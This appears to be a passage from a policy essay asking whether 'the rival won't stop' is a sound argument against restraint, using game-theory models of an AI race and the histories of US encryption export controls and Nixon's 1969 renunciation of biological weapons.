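Katzke and Futerman accept that artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly every cognitive task, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. Those who favour racing start from the same premises, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they count against it. A nuclear-armed rival about to lose the race would have a reason to attack the leader's data centres. An AI able to defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous to lose control of, and the sudden leap in ability that such an advantage requires would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people who commanded it could overthrow their own constitution. A state that understood all this would prefer that nobody build the system, which makes the situation a stag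 hunt, a game in which each side does best to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same.

This argument works only against someone who accepts the premise of decisive advantage, so it would not work against Prasad and Welch, who fear that a modest lag could tempt China into war.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state that cares only about its survival does race. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which the United States considers as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control. So the United States builds, and it would hold back only if the chance of China going ahead fell below 10%. Katzke and Futerman would say that verification could lower that chance, and that building also risks war, which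 their example ignores. But in their example, a state that wants nobody to build superintelligence will still build it unless it has some confidence that its rival will refrain, although the evidence need not be perfect.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma in the first table and change its payoffs. They lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race leaves less time for safety research and makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a winner may not gain the power to dominate. Racing alone is then worth the same as mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

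This is true only if "dominant" means strictly dominant. If the rival holds back, we get 3 either way, and if it races, we get 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so on these numbers any doubt that the rival will hold back is a reason to race. Their case for restraint must therefore rest on factors outside that table, namely how our own conduct influences the rival and how deterrence and cooperation can dissuade it from racing.

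The paper declines to advise a country whose opponent is certain to race. One reason, given in a footnote, is that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. If it is, mutual racing could be worse than losing, and the game would change from a stag hunt to chicken. The paper sets this possibility aside, so it does not answer the hardest case for the argument.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to answer this question with a numerical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Dung is one of the seven authors, and two others work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter and campaigns against superintelligence. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and a state that wins after pausing has no chance of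 causing one. A safe victory is worth 1, and C is how bad a catastrophe is on the same scale, so C = 5 means that a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe victory is good. The paper also varies how much the loser suffers and a parameter σ, "technological uncertainty", which in its formulas determines how much speed a racer gains over a pauser.

Their formulas give the value of C above which pausing is the better choice. For two equal rivals these come out as follows:

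| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, racing helps a lot (σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, racing helps less (σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds the game is a stag hunt. Below the lower one both states race, and above the higher one each state pauses whatever the other does. The gap in the first row is wide because pausing alone does little for safety. If both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If we pause while the rival races, that chance falls only to about 12%, because the reckless rival usually wins, and our chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%. In the last row, pausing alone leaves us a 32% chance of winning, and a much smaller catastrophe is enough to justify pausing.

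The thresholds also differ between leaders and followers. Suppose σ is 0.1, C is 2, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides behaved alike. The follower should then race even though the leader pauses. The leader should still pause, although its rival will not stop, because the leader's advantage survives the delay. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Subversion". Of the four conditions, the response condition holds here and the lead condition fails.

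A weakness of this model is that its "pause" is closer to slow and careful development than to a ban. When both states pause, one of them still goes on to win, only safely. This makes pausing look like less of a sacrifice than a ban would be, because nobody gives up the benefits of superintelligence. The assumption that pausing removes all the risk is also generous.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly see loss of control as costly, so the thresholds may come within reach. Their evidence is open letters, polls and the founding of AI safety institutes, which show concern but don't measure C. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the paper from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, they concede that present investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth it. They claim only that a moratorium is not *necessarily*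 against a state's interest.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that leading is worth 100 to us, the rival's leading is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −500. If we race, there is a 10% chance of disaster, and if there is no disaster, we have an 80% chance of leading. The expected value of racing is 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 72 − 50 = 22.

Suppose a large unilateral slowdown cuts our chance of leading to 40%. If d is the remaining risk of disaster, slowing is worth 40(1 − d) − 500d, or 40 − 540d. That beats the 22 from racing only if d is below about 3.3%, so the slowdown would have to remove two-thirds of the risk.

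A small slowdown might cut our chance of leading only to 75%. It would then be worth 75 − 575d, which beats the 22 from racing if d is below about 9.2%, so removing a twelfth of the danger is enough. A person could reasonably reject the large slowdown and support the small one, even though the rival behaves the same way and disaster is equally bad in both cases. "They won't stop" is therefore not an argument against restraint in general, and using it against a particular measure requires an estimate of how much that measure would reduce our chance of leading.

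So far d has been a single number, as if our own conduct settled it. But if the rival goes on racing and wins, its AI could cause the disaster. Suppose that the danger depends on whichever side leads, and that a rival in the lead would also carry a 10% risk. Racing is still worth 22. After the large slowdown, the rival leads 60% of the time, which alone brings a 6% chance of disaster that no precautions of ours can remove. Even if our own project were perfectly safe, slowing would be worth 40 − 30 = 10, which is less than racing. This table shows how low our own risk, which is 10% if we race, would have to fall for each slowdown to be worth it:

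| Rival's risk if it leads | Value of racing | Large slowdown (40% chance of leading) | Small slowdown (75% chance of leading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 | below 3.3% | below 9.6% |
| 10% | 22 | impossible | below 9.0% |
| 20% | 12 | impossible | below 8.4% |

A dangerous rival greatly strengthens the argument against a large unilateral slowdown but hardly affects the argument against a small one. With a 10% risk on the rival's side, a slowdown can be worthwhile only if we keep at least a 48% chance of leading.

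The choice also depends on how bad a disaster would be. If its value were below −800, a large slowdown that made our own project perfectly safe would be better than racing, even if the rival kept racing. If the slowdown only halved our risk, to 5%, the value would have to be below −1,700. People who take disaster to mean human extinction may well accept numbers like these, and for them the game against a determined rival is chicken.

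All this assumes that the rival ignores what we do. Suppose instead that both sides might adopt the large slowdown, and that if both did, each project's risk would halve to 5% and our chance of leading would stay at 80%. Mutual slowing is then worth 51 to us. Racing while the rival slows is worth 33.5, if it raises our chance of leading to 90%. Slowing while the rival races is worth −2, and mutual racing is worth 22, as before. This is a stag hunt, and slowing is the better choice if we think it more than 58% likely that the rival will slow too. We can't work out from a table of payoffs whether China would slow. A trial halt like Lifland's would need less confidence that the rival will slow, because it risks less of the lead.

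### What the simple models leave out

Countries make many choices about AI, and each can react to the other's last one. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to repeated rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive. Until it does, the countries collect ordinary returns on their AI programmes. In the version with numbers above, let c be 10, which makes a single round a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as its ordinary returns exceed those of accelerating alone by about 1.1 a round. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be 10. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when people believe that AGI is close. Restraint may not bring higher ordinary returns than accelerating alone, since a country that accelerates alone might expect more business. But if AGI is far enough off and each side threatens to accelerate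 for good once the other does, mutual restraint only has to bring higher returns than mutual racing. For the threat to work, each side must be able to see what the other is doing.

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each permanently stop developing their technology, and suggest that the model may also apply to states. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and the risk of a disaster that wipes out both rises as the more advanced firm goes further. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where the danger of continuing outweighs the extra profit even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops at that point can therefore expect its rival to stop too, out of self-interest and without a treaty.

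Whether firms race depends on how much they trust each other and how quickly they notice each other's decisions. In one version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is worthwhile from the start if the other firm also stops, but that the rival may be a type that never stops. If a firm thinks this is likely enough, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms almost never race forever. Faster detection does not always help, because it also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. The model gives some support to people who say that a rival will not stop, because a strong enough belief that it won't leads to a race even when the belief is wrong.

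Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), replaces the choice between racing and stopping with a choice of speed. Safety research advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. The paper compares two patterns of behavior, racing and pacing. Under pacing, the leader runs up to a certain distance ahead of safety research and then pauses, while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. Once they are level, both wait for safety research to catch up if they are not too far ahead of it. Of the two patterns, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, both are at middling levels, and only pacing is when the danger is high. The follower's refusal to stop while behind is part of the pacing equilibrium and does not give the leader a reason to race. This resembles Amodei's idea of using a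 lead for safety, except that the follower in the model has its own reasons to slow down when it draws level.

Firms in this model count a disaster only as lost profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about everyone else's losses. It would be harder if firms could hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm that stopped pacing could then build a larger lead before its rival responded.

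Nearly all these results are for two sides. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five raised the danger from 50% to 80%, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more states would leave less room for a stable moratorium. Countries don't act as single players either. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies, but in the United States the companies have often been the ones proposing restraint. Roussel and colleagues point out that a party facing an election may choose a policy that harms the country over decades.

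**Disagreement about the risk.** In most of these models, both sides know how dangerous AI is and agree about it. Suppose instead that in the RAND model we put the cost of acceleration at 30 and the rival puts it at 10. We would hold back if the rival did, but the rival does better by accelerating whatever we do. Knowing this, we accelerate too, so one side's optimism is enough to start the race. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that put C above 8.9 would pause anyway, and its optimistic rival would probably win. Neither outcome requires the optimist to be hostile or to want domination. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the problem here is disagreement about the danger, so evidence about it might help more than inspections or penalties would.

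## Was the argument right about encryption exports?

Game theory shows when the argument would hold, but not whether a rival really carries on when we hold back. A dispute from the 1990s gives some evidence on that. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption, and American software companies objected that foreign firms would sell it anyway. In their argument, foreign suppliers were the rival that would not stop. Several groups checked whether those suppliers had filled the gap, which was possible because the restrictions were already in force.

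### What the United States restricted

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and every extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. For decades the State Department listed products that could keep messages secret as munitions, alongside weapons. Companies needed its permission to export them, but not to sell them in the United States.

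From 1992 the US government allowed the export of mass-market software if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. Programs often use a second, "public" key to exchange the first one safely, and the rules limited that to 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every key. Banks could buy stronger products, and foreign branches of American firms usually could too. A National Research Council committee of lawyers, computer scientists and people with intelligence experience examined these rules in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). It found no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and supposed it was a political compromise.

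By then 40 bits gave little protection. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, broke a 40-bit message in eight days with about 120 workstations. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with one $83,000 computer. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the American government, and its deputy director, William Crowell (1997), in *Prepared Statement of William P. Crowell*, told Congress how long 250 workstations would need on average to find a key:

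| Key length | Average time to find the key | Ordinary software could leave the country from |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 5.5 hours | 1992 |
| 56 bits | 41 years | the end of 1998 |
| 128 bits | 13 trillion times the age of the universe | 2000 |

The NSA wanted the controls because many of the messages it intercepted were not encrypted. Barbara McNamara, who later held Crowell's post, explained in *Statement for the Record* (1999) that governments and armed forces had been the main users of encryption. She expected other adversaries to adopt it once it came built into ordinary software. She also valued the licensing process because it let the agency examine products before export and see who was buying them.

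The National Research Council committee reported that intelligence officials accepted a long-term decline in what they could intercept, and it understood the aim of the controls to be delay. Showing that the controls could not stop the spread of encryption therefore did not refute the officials' case.

The Clinton administration also looked for a way to allow strong encryption and still let the government read encrypted data. Under its first plan, the Clipper Chip, the government would have held spare keys. Under the later plan, key recovery, private companies would hold them and give them to police who had court authority. Nobody in the United States had to take part, but the administration made it easy to export products with key recovery and difficult to export others. Most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product, so the administration hoped the export rules would also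 influence what Americans bought, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

### The industry's case

The Software Publishers Association, a trade group, wrote that "the only effect of the export controls is to cause economic harm" to American software companies. It reasoned that foreigners could buy equally good encryption elsewhere, so the controls didn't keep it from anyone and American firms lost the sales.

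This reasoning depends on foreign availability, meaning that buyers can get a controlled product from suppliers outside the country that controls it. When the Commerce Department controlled a product with both civilian and military uses, American export law already required it to consider whether foreigners sold something substantially equivalent. The State Department did not have to consider this for products on its munitions list.

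Wolfe (1998), in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, recounts that President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department in November 1996. His order exempted encryption from the foreign availability test, which might otherwise have helped the industry, on the grounds that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed and that the evidence was too secret for a court to examine.

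### Counting foreign products

In late 1994 the White House ordered a study of the industry's claims, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Presidential Review Directives*. The Commerce Department and the NSA finished it in July 1995 and released a declassified version six months later. William Reinsch, an under secretary of commerce, described the method to the Senate in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy* (1996). Staff at 31 embassies reported on demand in their host countries, and NSA codebreakers examined 28 foreign products that the government had bought. About 200 American firms received a questionnaire, and 36 answered. Reinsch concluded that many companies could not or would not put a figure on their losses.

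They found that nearly all the general-purpose software with encryption, such as word processors and databases, was American. The controls had hardly affected its sales so far, because people don't choose a word processor for its encryption. But makers of specialised security products faced real competition from Britain, Germany and Israel. Many American makers could sell only at home, since a security product with weak encryption is of little use.

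The Commerce Department's 1996 press release, *Department of Commerce Releases Study on the International Market for Encryption Software*, added that some foreign products protected their users less well than advertised. It also said that American and foreign export controls were slowing the growth of the market, as intended. The NSA had an interest in finding foreign products weak, and 28 is a small sample. But Reinsch also reported findings that suited the industry, including that foreign products advertising strong encryption were taking business from American ones whether or not the advertising was true.

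The industry preferred a catalogue kept by Trusted Information Systems, a security company, which listed 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The company had physical copies of fewer than a tenth of them. The National Research Council committee read brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found serious faults. One British program accepted one-character keys, and an Israeli one came with a "super-password" supplied by the vendor. Yet the committee had no reason to think that American security products were better on average. It cited a magazine reviewer, unskilled in cryptography, who took less than two hours to open files protected by four of eight popular American programs.

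By 1999 the catalogue of foreign encryption products was harder to dismiss. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues updated it in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), using calls for information on mailing lists, trade magazines and web searches. They counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than the Data Encryption Standard (DES), then the usual 56-bit commercial cipher. They judged foreign and American products to be of comparable quality on average, but described no systematic test. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work.

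We can't tell from a count of products whether any of them mattered, but Hoffman and colleagues also described some of the companies. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than the exported versions of American browsers offered. Government advisers credited it with half of the European market for Internet banking software by 1998. Baltimore Technologies, based in Britain and Ireland, sold a program that sent traffic from a 40-bit American browser through its own 128-bit encryption. Both firms built their businesses on the American restriction. Because Baltimore's customers could keep using American browsers, the United States still sold the browser but no longer controlled the encryption.

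*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. That is fewer foreign products than in 1999, and very few of the earlier ones had survived. The two teams searched separately, so the fall does not show that the foreign industry shrank. In the survey's press release, *International Encryption Product Survey Finds 546 Non-US Products from 54 Countries* (Schneier on Security), Schneier argued that restricting only American products would drive criminals to foreign ones and hurt innocent users who did not know enough to switch. The survey supports his argument for 2016, but it is poor evidence about the 1990s because by 2016 the market had gone sixteen years without most of the controls.

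### Available, but in use?

None of these surveys counted users, and the government based its reply on that omission. Crowell told Congress that tens of millions of copies of commercial software contained encryption, but few people used it. He thought a good algorithm was perhaps 5% of what a secure system needs. Someone also has to issue the keys, certify whose they are and replace lost ones. Without these services, he said, a strong algorithm was like a bank vault door on a cardboard box. He also said that serious users did not rely on free programs from the Internet.

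In 1999 John Hamre, then deputy secretary of defense, gave the Defense Department's version of the argument in *Statement by The Honorable John J. Hamre*. He granted that individuals who took enough trouble could get strong encryption. But he said it was not yet everywhere abroad, and he saw no advantage in helping it reach America's enemies sooner.

On this reasoning an export control can work even if some software gets out, which would explain two cases that critics found ridiculous. Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail, and somebody else posted it on the Internet. The Justice Department began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 for breaking the export laws, and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. In the other case the State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but not a floppy disk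 with the same programs. Cryptographers objected that terrorists could type in the programs from the book.

The National Research Council committee found some logic in both decisions. Two copies of a good program abroad don't threaten any intelligence service, but 20 million copies might. People who have to type in a long program will make mistakes or give up, so each obstacle reduces the number of users a little. The committee still thought the system looked "manifestly ridiculous" when taken this far.

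It concluded that the controls had significantly slowed the use of encryption around the world. Over half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and hardly any foreign firms offered general-purpose software with encryption built in. Large companies, which decide what becomes common, wanted products from established vendors who would support them. The controls had no effect on the major powers, which used their own ciphers.

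But the committee also noticed that few Americans used encryption, although no law stopped them from buying strong products. The United States is the closest thing to a comparison group, so many people abroad would probably not have used encryption even without export controls.

The comparison is imperfect because the controls affected Americans too. Netscape offered its browser for download with 40-bit keys because foreigners could also download it. It sold a stronger version in American shops, but far more Americans used the download. Microsoft planned to ship a new version of Windows NT worldwide with 40-bit encryption as the default. The controls therefore probably explain some of the weak protection both in the United States and abroad, but nobody could separate their effect from that of a lack of interest.

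### How the controls ended

In 1996 the National Research Council committee recommended relaxing the controls without abolishing them. It wanted companies to be able to export 56-bit DES easily, but it also wanted to keep some controls on stronger products to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies. It feared that stricter rules would create foreign competitors, whose products the American government would find harder to examine or influence.

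The administration moved more slowly. In the first eight months of its new policy, 37 companies submitted plans to build key recovery into their products in return for easier exports, but it never caught on with customers. At the end of 1998 the government dropped the condition. It allowed exports of 56-bit products worldwide, and of stronger ones to banks, medical organisations and online merchants in 46 countries, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, though the committee had expected such keys to be good enough for most purposes for a decade.

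In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which most of the major producers coordinate their export controls, agreed to control strong encryption. McNamara cited this as proof that other governments shared the American view. But in September 1999 the White House announced a much looser policy, and from January 2000 companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length to almost every country after a single review.

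Meanwhile the courts were considering an objection that did not depend on foreign suppliers, which was that the controls restricted speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In April 1996 a federal judge, Marilyn Patel, held that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment, although another court had dismissed a similar suit by Karn a few weeks earlier. An appeals panel sided with Bernstein in May 1999. The full court agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before it could decide. Because the lawsuits, lobbying, bills in Congress and foreign competition all came at once, the change in the rules does not show which objection was right.

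### The weak ciphers that stayed behind

Some of the damage came to light only in 2015. When a browser connects to a secure website, it sends a list of the ciphers it can use, and the two sides settle on one. Many servers had kept the weak export ciphers on their lists so that foreign browsers could connect, and nobody had taken them off. Researchers from INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA found a way to exploit this, which became known as FREAK. It works as follows:

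1. The browser asks the server for strong encryption.
2. An attacker who controls part of the connection changes the request, so that it asks for an export cipher.
3. The server answers with a 512-bit public key.
4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key although it never asked for one.
5. The attacker breaks the key by factoring it and reads the traffic.

Specialists had thought the export ciphers were harmless by then, the cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Attack of the week* (2015). They believed that modern browsers would refuse them, that hardly any servers still offered them, and that breaking a new key for every connection would be too much work. But many browsers accepted them, Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reported, and so did many servers. At first, 36.7% of secure web servers with certificates that browsers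 trust were vulnerable, as were 9.6% of the million most popular domains, according to Censys' *The FREAK Attack*.

Later that year Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described a second attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. It uses the export version of Diffie-Hellman, a different method for agreeing on keys in which both sides start from a shared set of public numbers. After a week of calculations on one 512-bit set, the researchers could break any connection that used it in about a minute. They found that 82% of vulnerable servers used the same set, so one week's work exposed 7% of the million most popular secure sites.

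These figures are for exposed sites, not thefts. Still, controls meant to weaken foreigners' encryption left sites and browsers all over the world, including American ones, open to attack fifteen years after the controls had mostly ended.

### Did the agencies lose their access?

The intelligence agencies have not published what they lost after 2000, so the evidence is indirect. Most web pages still travelled unencrypted in the early 2010s, so any loss of access was not sudden. Some encrypted traffic was also vulnerable. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a government could break the most widely shared 1024-bit sets of numbers used in Diffie-Hellman, and that breaking one set would let it read connections to 66% of the servers that companies use for private networks. They thought leaked NSA documents were consistent with the agency having done this. If that inference is right, the agency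 kept much of its access without help from export rules, because 1024 bits was ordinary strength, not export-grade.

Crowell's reply to the industry also weakens the case for the controls. If people went without encryption because nobody had built the systems to support it, allowing exports would not quickly have made them use it. The agencies could answer that they worried about particular terrorists and smugglers, who might have adopted encryption early. Overall web traffic figures can neither confirm nor rule this out.

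### The case against the four conditions

Here the restraint is an export control, and the lead is the dominance of American companies in the world software market.

**The response condition** was partly false in the mid-1990s. Foreign firms sold security products, but they were not meeting the demand for encryption in word processors, browsers and operating systems, where most people would first encounter it. By 1999 the condition was closer to true, as foreign products had become better and more numerous. The export control contributed to this, because Brokat and Baltimore won customers whom American firms could not serve. Some rivals therefore went faster because the United States held back.

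**The lead condition** probably failed. The National Research Council committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of a hundred. Its lowest estimate was a few hundred million dollars a year, a large loss for the small firms affected but a small one for the industry as a whole. Brokat won a niche, but American companies still dominated browsers and operating systems after 2000. The lead might have suffered if the controls had lasted much longer. Companies rarely replace software they have built their systems around, so a foreign firm that sold to them first could have been hard to displace.

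**The stakes condition** is hard to judge because only the agencies know what intelligence the controls preserved. But the controls cost companies business and left ordinary people with weak encryption. The industry's version of the argument left out the weak encryption, which may have been the greater harm.

**The alternatives condition** was doubtful too. The government tried key recovery, but customers didn't want it. It also tried coordinating with other countries, and the Wassenaar agreement showed that other governments were willing to restrain their own firms. But each member applied the agreement through its own laws, and some had been more lenient than the United States. In hindsight, the committee's gradual relaxation looks like the best measure, because it kept some of the delay while it lasted.

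So the industry overstated its case in the mid-1990s when it said the controls did nothing but harm American firms. The controls had caused some delay, though nobody knows how much, and had also weakened Americans' own security. By the end of the decade the industry's claim was much closer to the truth, and it was right to relax the controls.

The dispute also shows that a good test of foreign availability would measure how many of the people we worry about would get an equally good substitute, and how soon, rather than count products. The National Research Council committee noticed that the two sides were not discussing the same date. Officials looked at what foreigners were selling at the time, while companies looked at what foreigners would be selling by the time a new product was ready, so both could be right about the date they had in mind.

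### How encryption differs from AI

Strong encryption protects its users, most of whom are not spies or criminals. Its spread was therefore mostly good, although it made intelligence gathering harder, and this was a reason to lift the controls even if no foreign firm had sold any. Slowing AI would also delay benefits. But Carlsmith and Amodei worry that building and running an AI system can be dangerous even if its owner means well, which no one feared about encryption software.

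Encryption software was also unusually hard to contain. Anyone with one copy could make a million more, and people could carry the ideas behind it across borders in their memory. The committee thought that hardware could be controlled about as well as conventional weapons, a judgment that matters for the controls on AI chips.

The export controls mainly restricted sales. American companies and universities could go on improving their ciphers, so the country lost some customers but little knowledge. Banisar, in *Stopping Science*, accuses the agencies of threatening academic cryptographers as well, and the rules on "technical data" were vague enough that a professor could wonder whether it was legal to teach a course to foreign students. But the agencies did not stop the research. A pause in training AI models would stop invention as well as sales, so the survival of the American software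 industry under export controls is weak evidence that American AI companies would keep their lead through a pause.

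## Was the argument right about biological weapons and risky pathogen research?

Foreign firms filled only part of the gap left by the American encryption rules, but the Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States gave up its own in 1969. Over the next two decades, it secretly built the largest such programme in history. Anyone who had told President Richard Nixon that Moscow would not stop would have been right, but the United States lost very little by giving up the weapons.

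Biologists have also stopped some of their own experiments several times since 1974 because they feared accidents or misuse. Their possible rivals were other laboratories as well as other governments, and some of those rivals stopped too.

### Why Nixon did not wait for Moscow

Biological weapons spread bacteria, viruses or toxins to sicken or kill people, animals or crops. The United States had been developing them since the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the country would renounce them, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research, such as work on vaccines, regardless of what the Soviet Union did.

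The decision followed a review of chemical and biological weapons policy that Nixon had ordered in May. The main argument was military. Germs take days to work, depend on the weather, and can spread to the attacker's own troops or to neutral countries, so officials could think of few situations in which a commander would choose them. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that if an enemy used them first, the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

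Another argument came from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. He pointed out that biological weapons added little to a large nuclear arsenal but were cheap and could make a small, poor country dangerous. He also noted that American research was showing everyone how to build them.

The Soviet Union did learn from American research. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told Congress that Soviet scientists had drawn on two books by a veteran of the American wartime programme. Almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American programme before 1969. The Pentagon had also carelessly published technical details of its germ bomblets, which the Soviet military apparently copied.

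The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* includes a letter to Kissinger from Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, who warned that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if U.S. policy on these weapons stayed unsettled. Yost hoped that Nixon would seek ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, a ban on using chemical and bacteriological weapons in war that the United States had signed but never ratified.

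The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of retaliating in kind. The weapons did have some military use. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the American military had tested live pathogens over large areas of the Pacific in the 1960s and that the programme had just reached fruition after 25 years. So "limited military use" meant that the weapons were of little use to a country that already had nuclear ones. Nixon and Kissinger may not have thought the decision very important, since neither mentions it in his memoirs, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

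### A treaty without inspectors

Britain, which had already given up its own biological weapons, proposed a treaty in 1969 to ban them everywhere. Its draft prohibited research on the weapons and provided for on-site inspection. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States, and the two countries removed both provisions. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

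The Soviet programme began in 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports, citing a scientist who worked in the programme, that by the late 1960s many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless and the high command considered ending it. Zilinskas thinks Nixon's decision may have strengthened these sceptics.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant biochemist, wanted money for molecular genetics, a field in which Soviet science had fallen far behind. In 1970 or early 1971 he wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee that the new techniques were vital to national defence. Former colleagues said that he cared little about weapons. According to one story, which may be apocryphal, he remarked that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs but that one weapon would win full support. Yefim Smirnov, the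 general in charge of the existing biological weapons programme, used Ovchinnikov's ideas to win over the general staff.

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty, the Central Committee approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. By Leitenberg's count, the expanded programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. Many of them belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian work. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. Scientists tried to produce strains that would defeat vaccines, antibiotics and detection, but the strains in the stockpile were still unmodified in 1990.

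In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. The wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond it, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and the Soviet foreign ministry answered that the Americans were harming the treaty and destroying détente.

The deception worked until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Over the next two years American and British leaders and officials raised the programme with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Soviet documents show that Gorbachev knew about it and denied it anyway. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted under American pressure that the programme had existed and promised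 to close it.

Yeltsin did not get his way. The generals who had run the programme kept their jobs, and Russian negotiators stalled the inspections he had agreed to. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials have again said that the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

### What did American restraint cost?

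The answer depends partly on what the Soviet weapons could do. Smithson (2013) told Congress that the Soviet Union had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox, mainly to attack American and other Western targets away from the battlefield. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a plan to follow a nuclear attack with waves of plague to kill the survivors.

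Leitenberg disagrees about the range. He found bomber sprays and air-dropped bomblets, neither of which could reach the United States beyond Alaska, and no evidence of a germ warhead for long-range missiles. He concludes that the targets must have been Europe and China. The evidence for a plan to attack survivors is also weaker than the newspaper's account implies. Zilinskas writes that none of the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed had the clearance to know how commanders meant to use the weapons, so their answers were educated guesses. Leitenberg's account seems better because it rests on the delivery systems the Soviet military had.

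Even if Smithson is right and the weapons could have reached American cities, an American stock of anthrax would not have stopped them. It could only have helped deter the Soviet Union from using them, and the nuclear arsenal already did that. A country in ruins after a nuclear war would have gained little from being able to spread plague in return.

The United States did lose some knowledge. A country that had gone on making germ weapons might have guessed sooner what genetic engineering made possible. Zilinskas thinks all the NATO countries were badly prepared for the weapons the Soviet Union was developing. But the remedy would have been better vaccines, detectors and intelligence, all of which Nixon's decision allowed. American intelligence on the Soviet programme was also poor before 1969.

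The Soviet Union did not gain much either. It had to hide the programme, so it could not use the weapons to deter anyone. The only people its anthrax is known to have killed were Soviet citizens.

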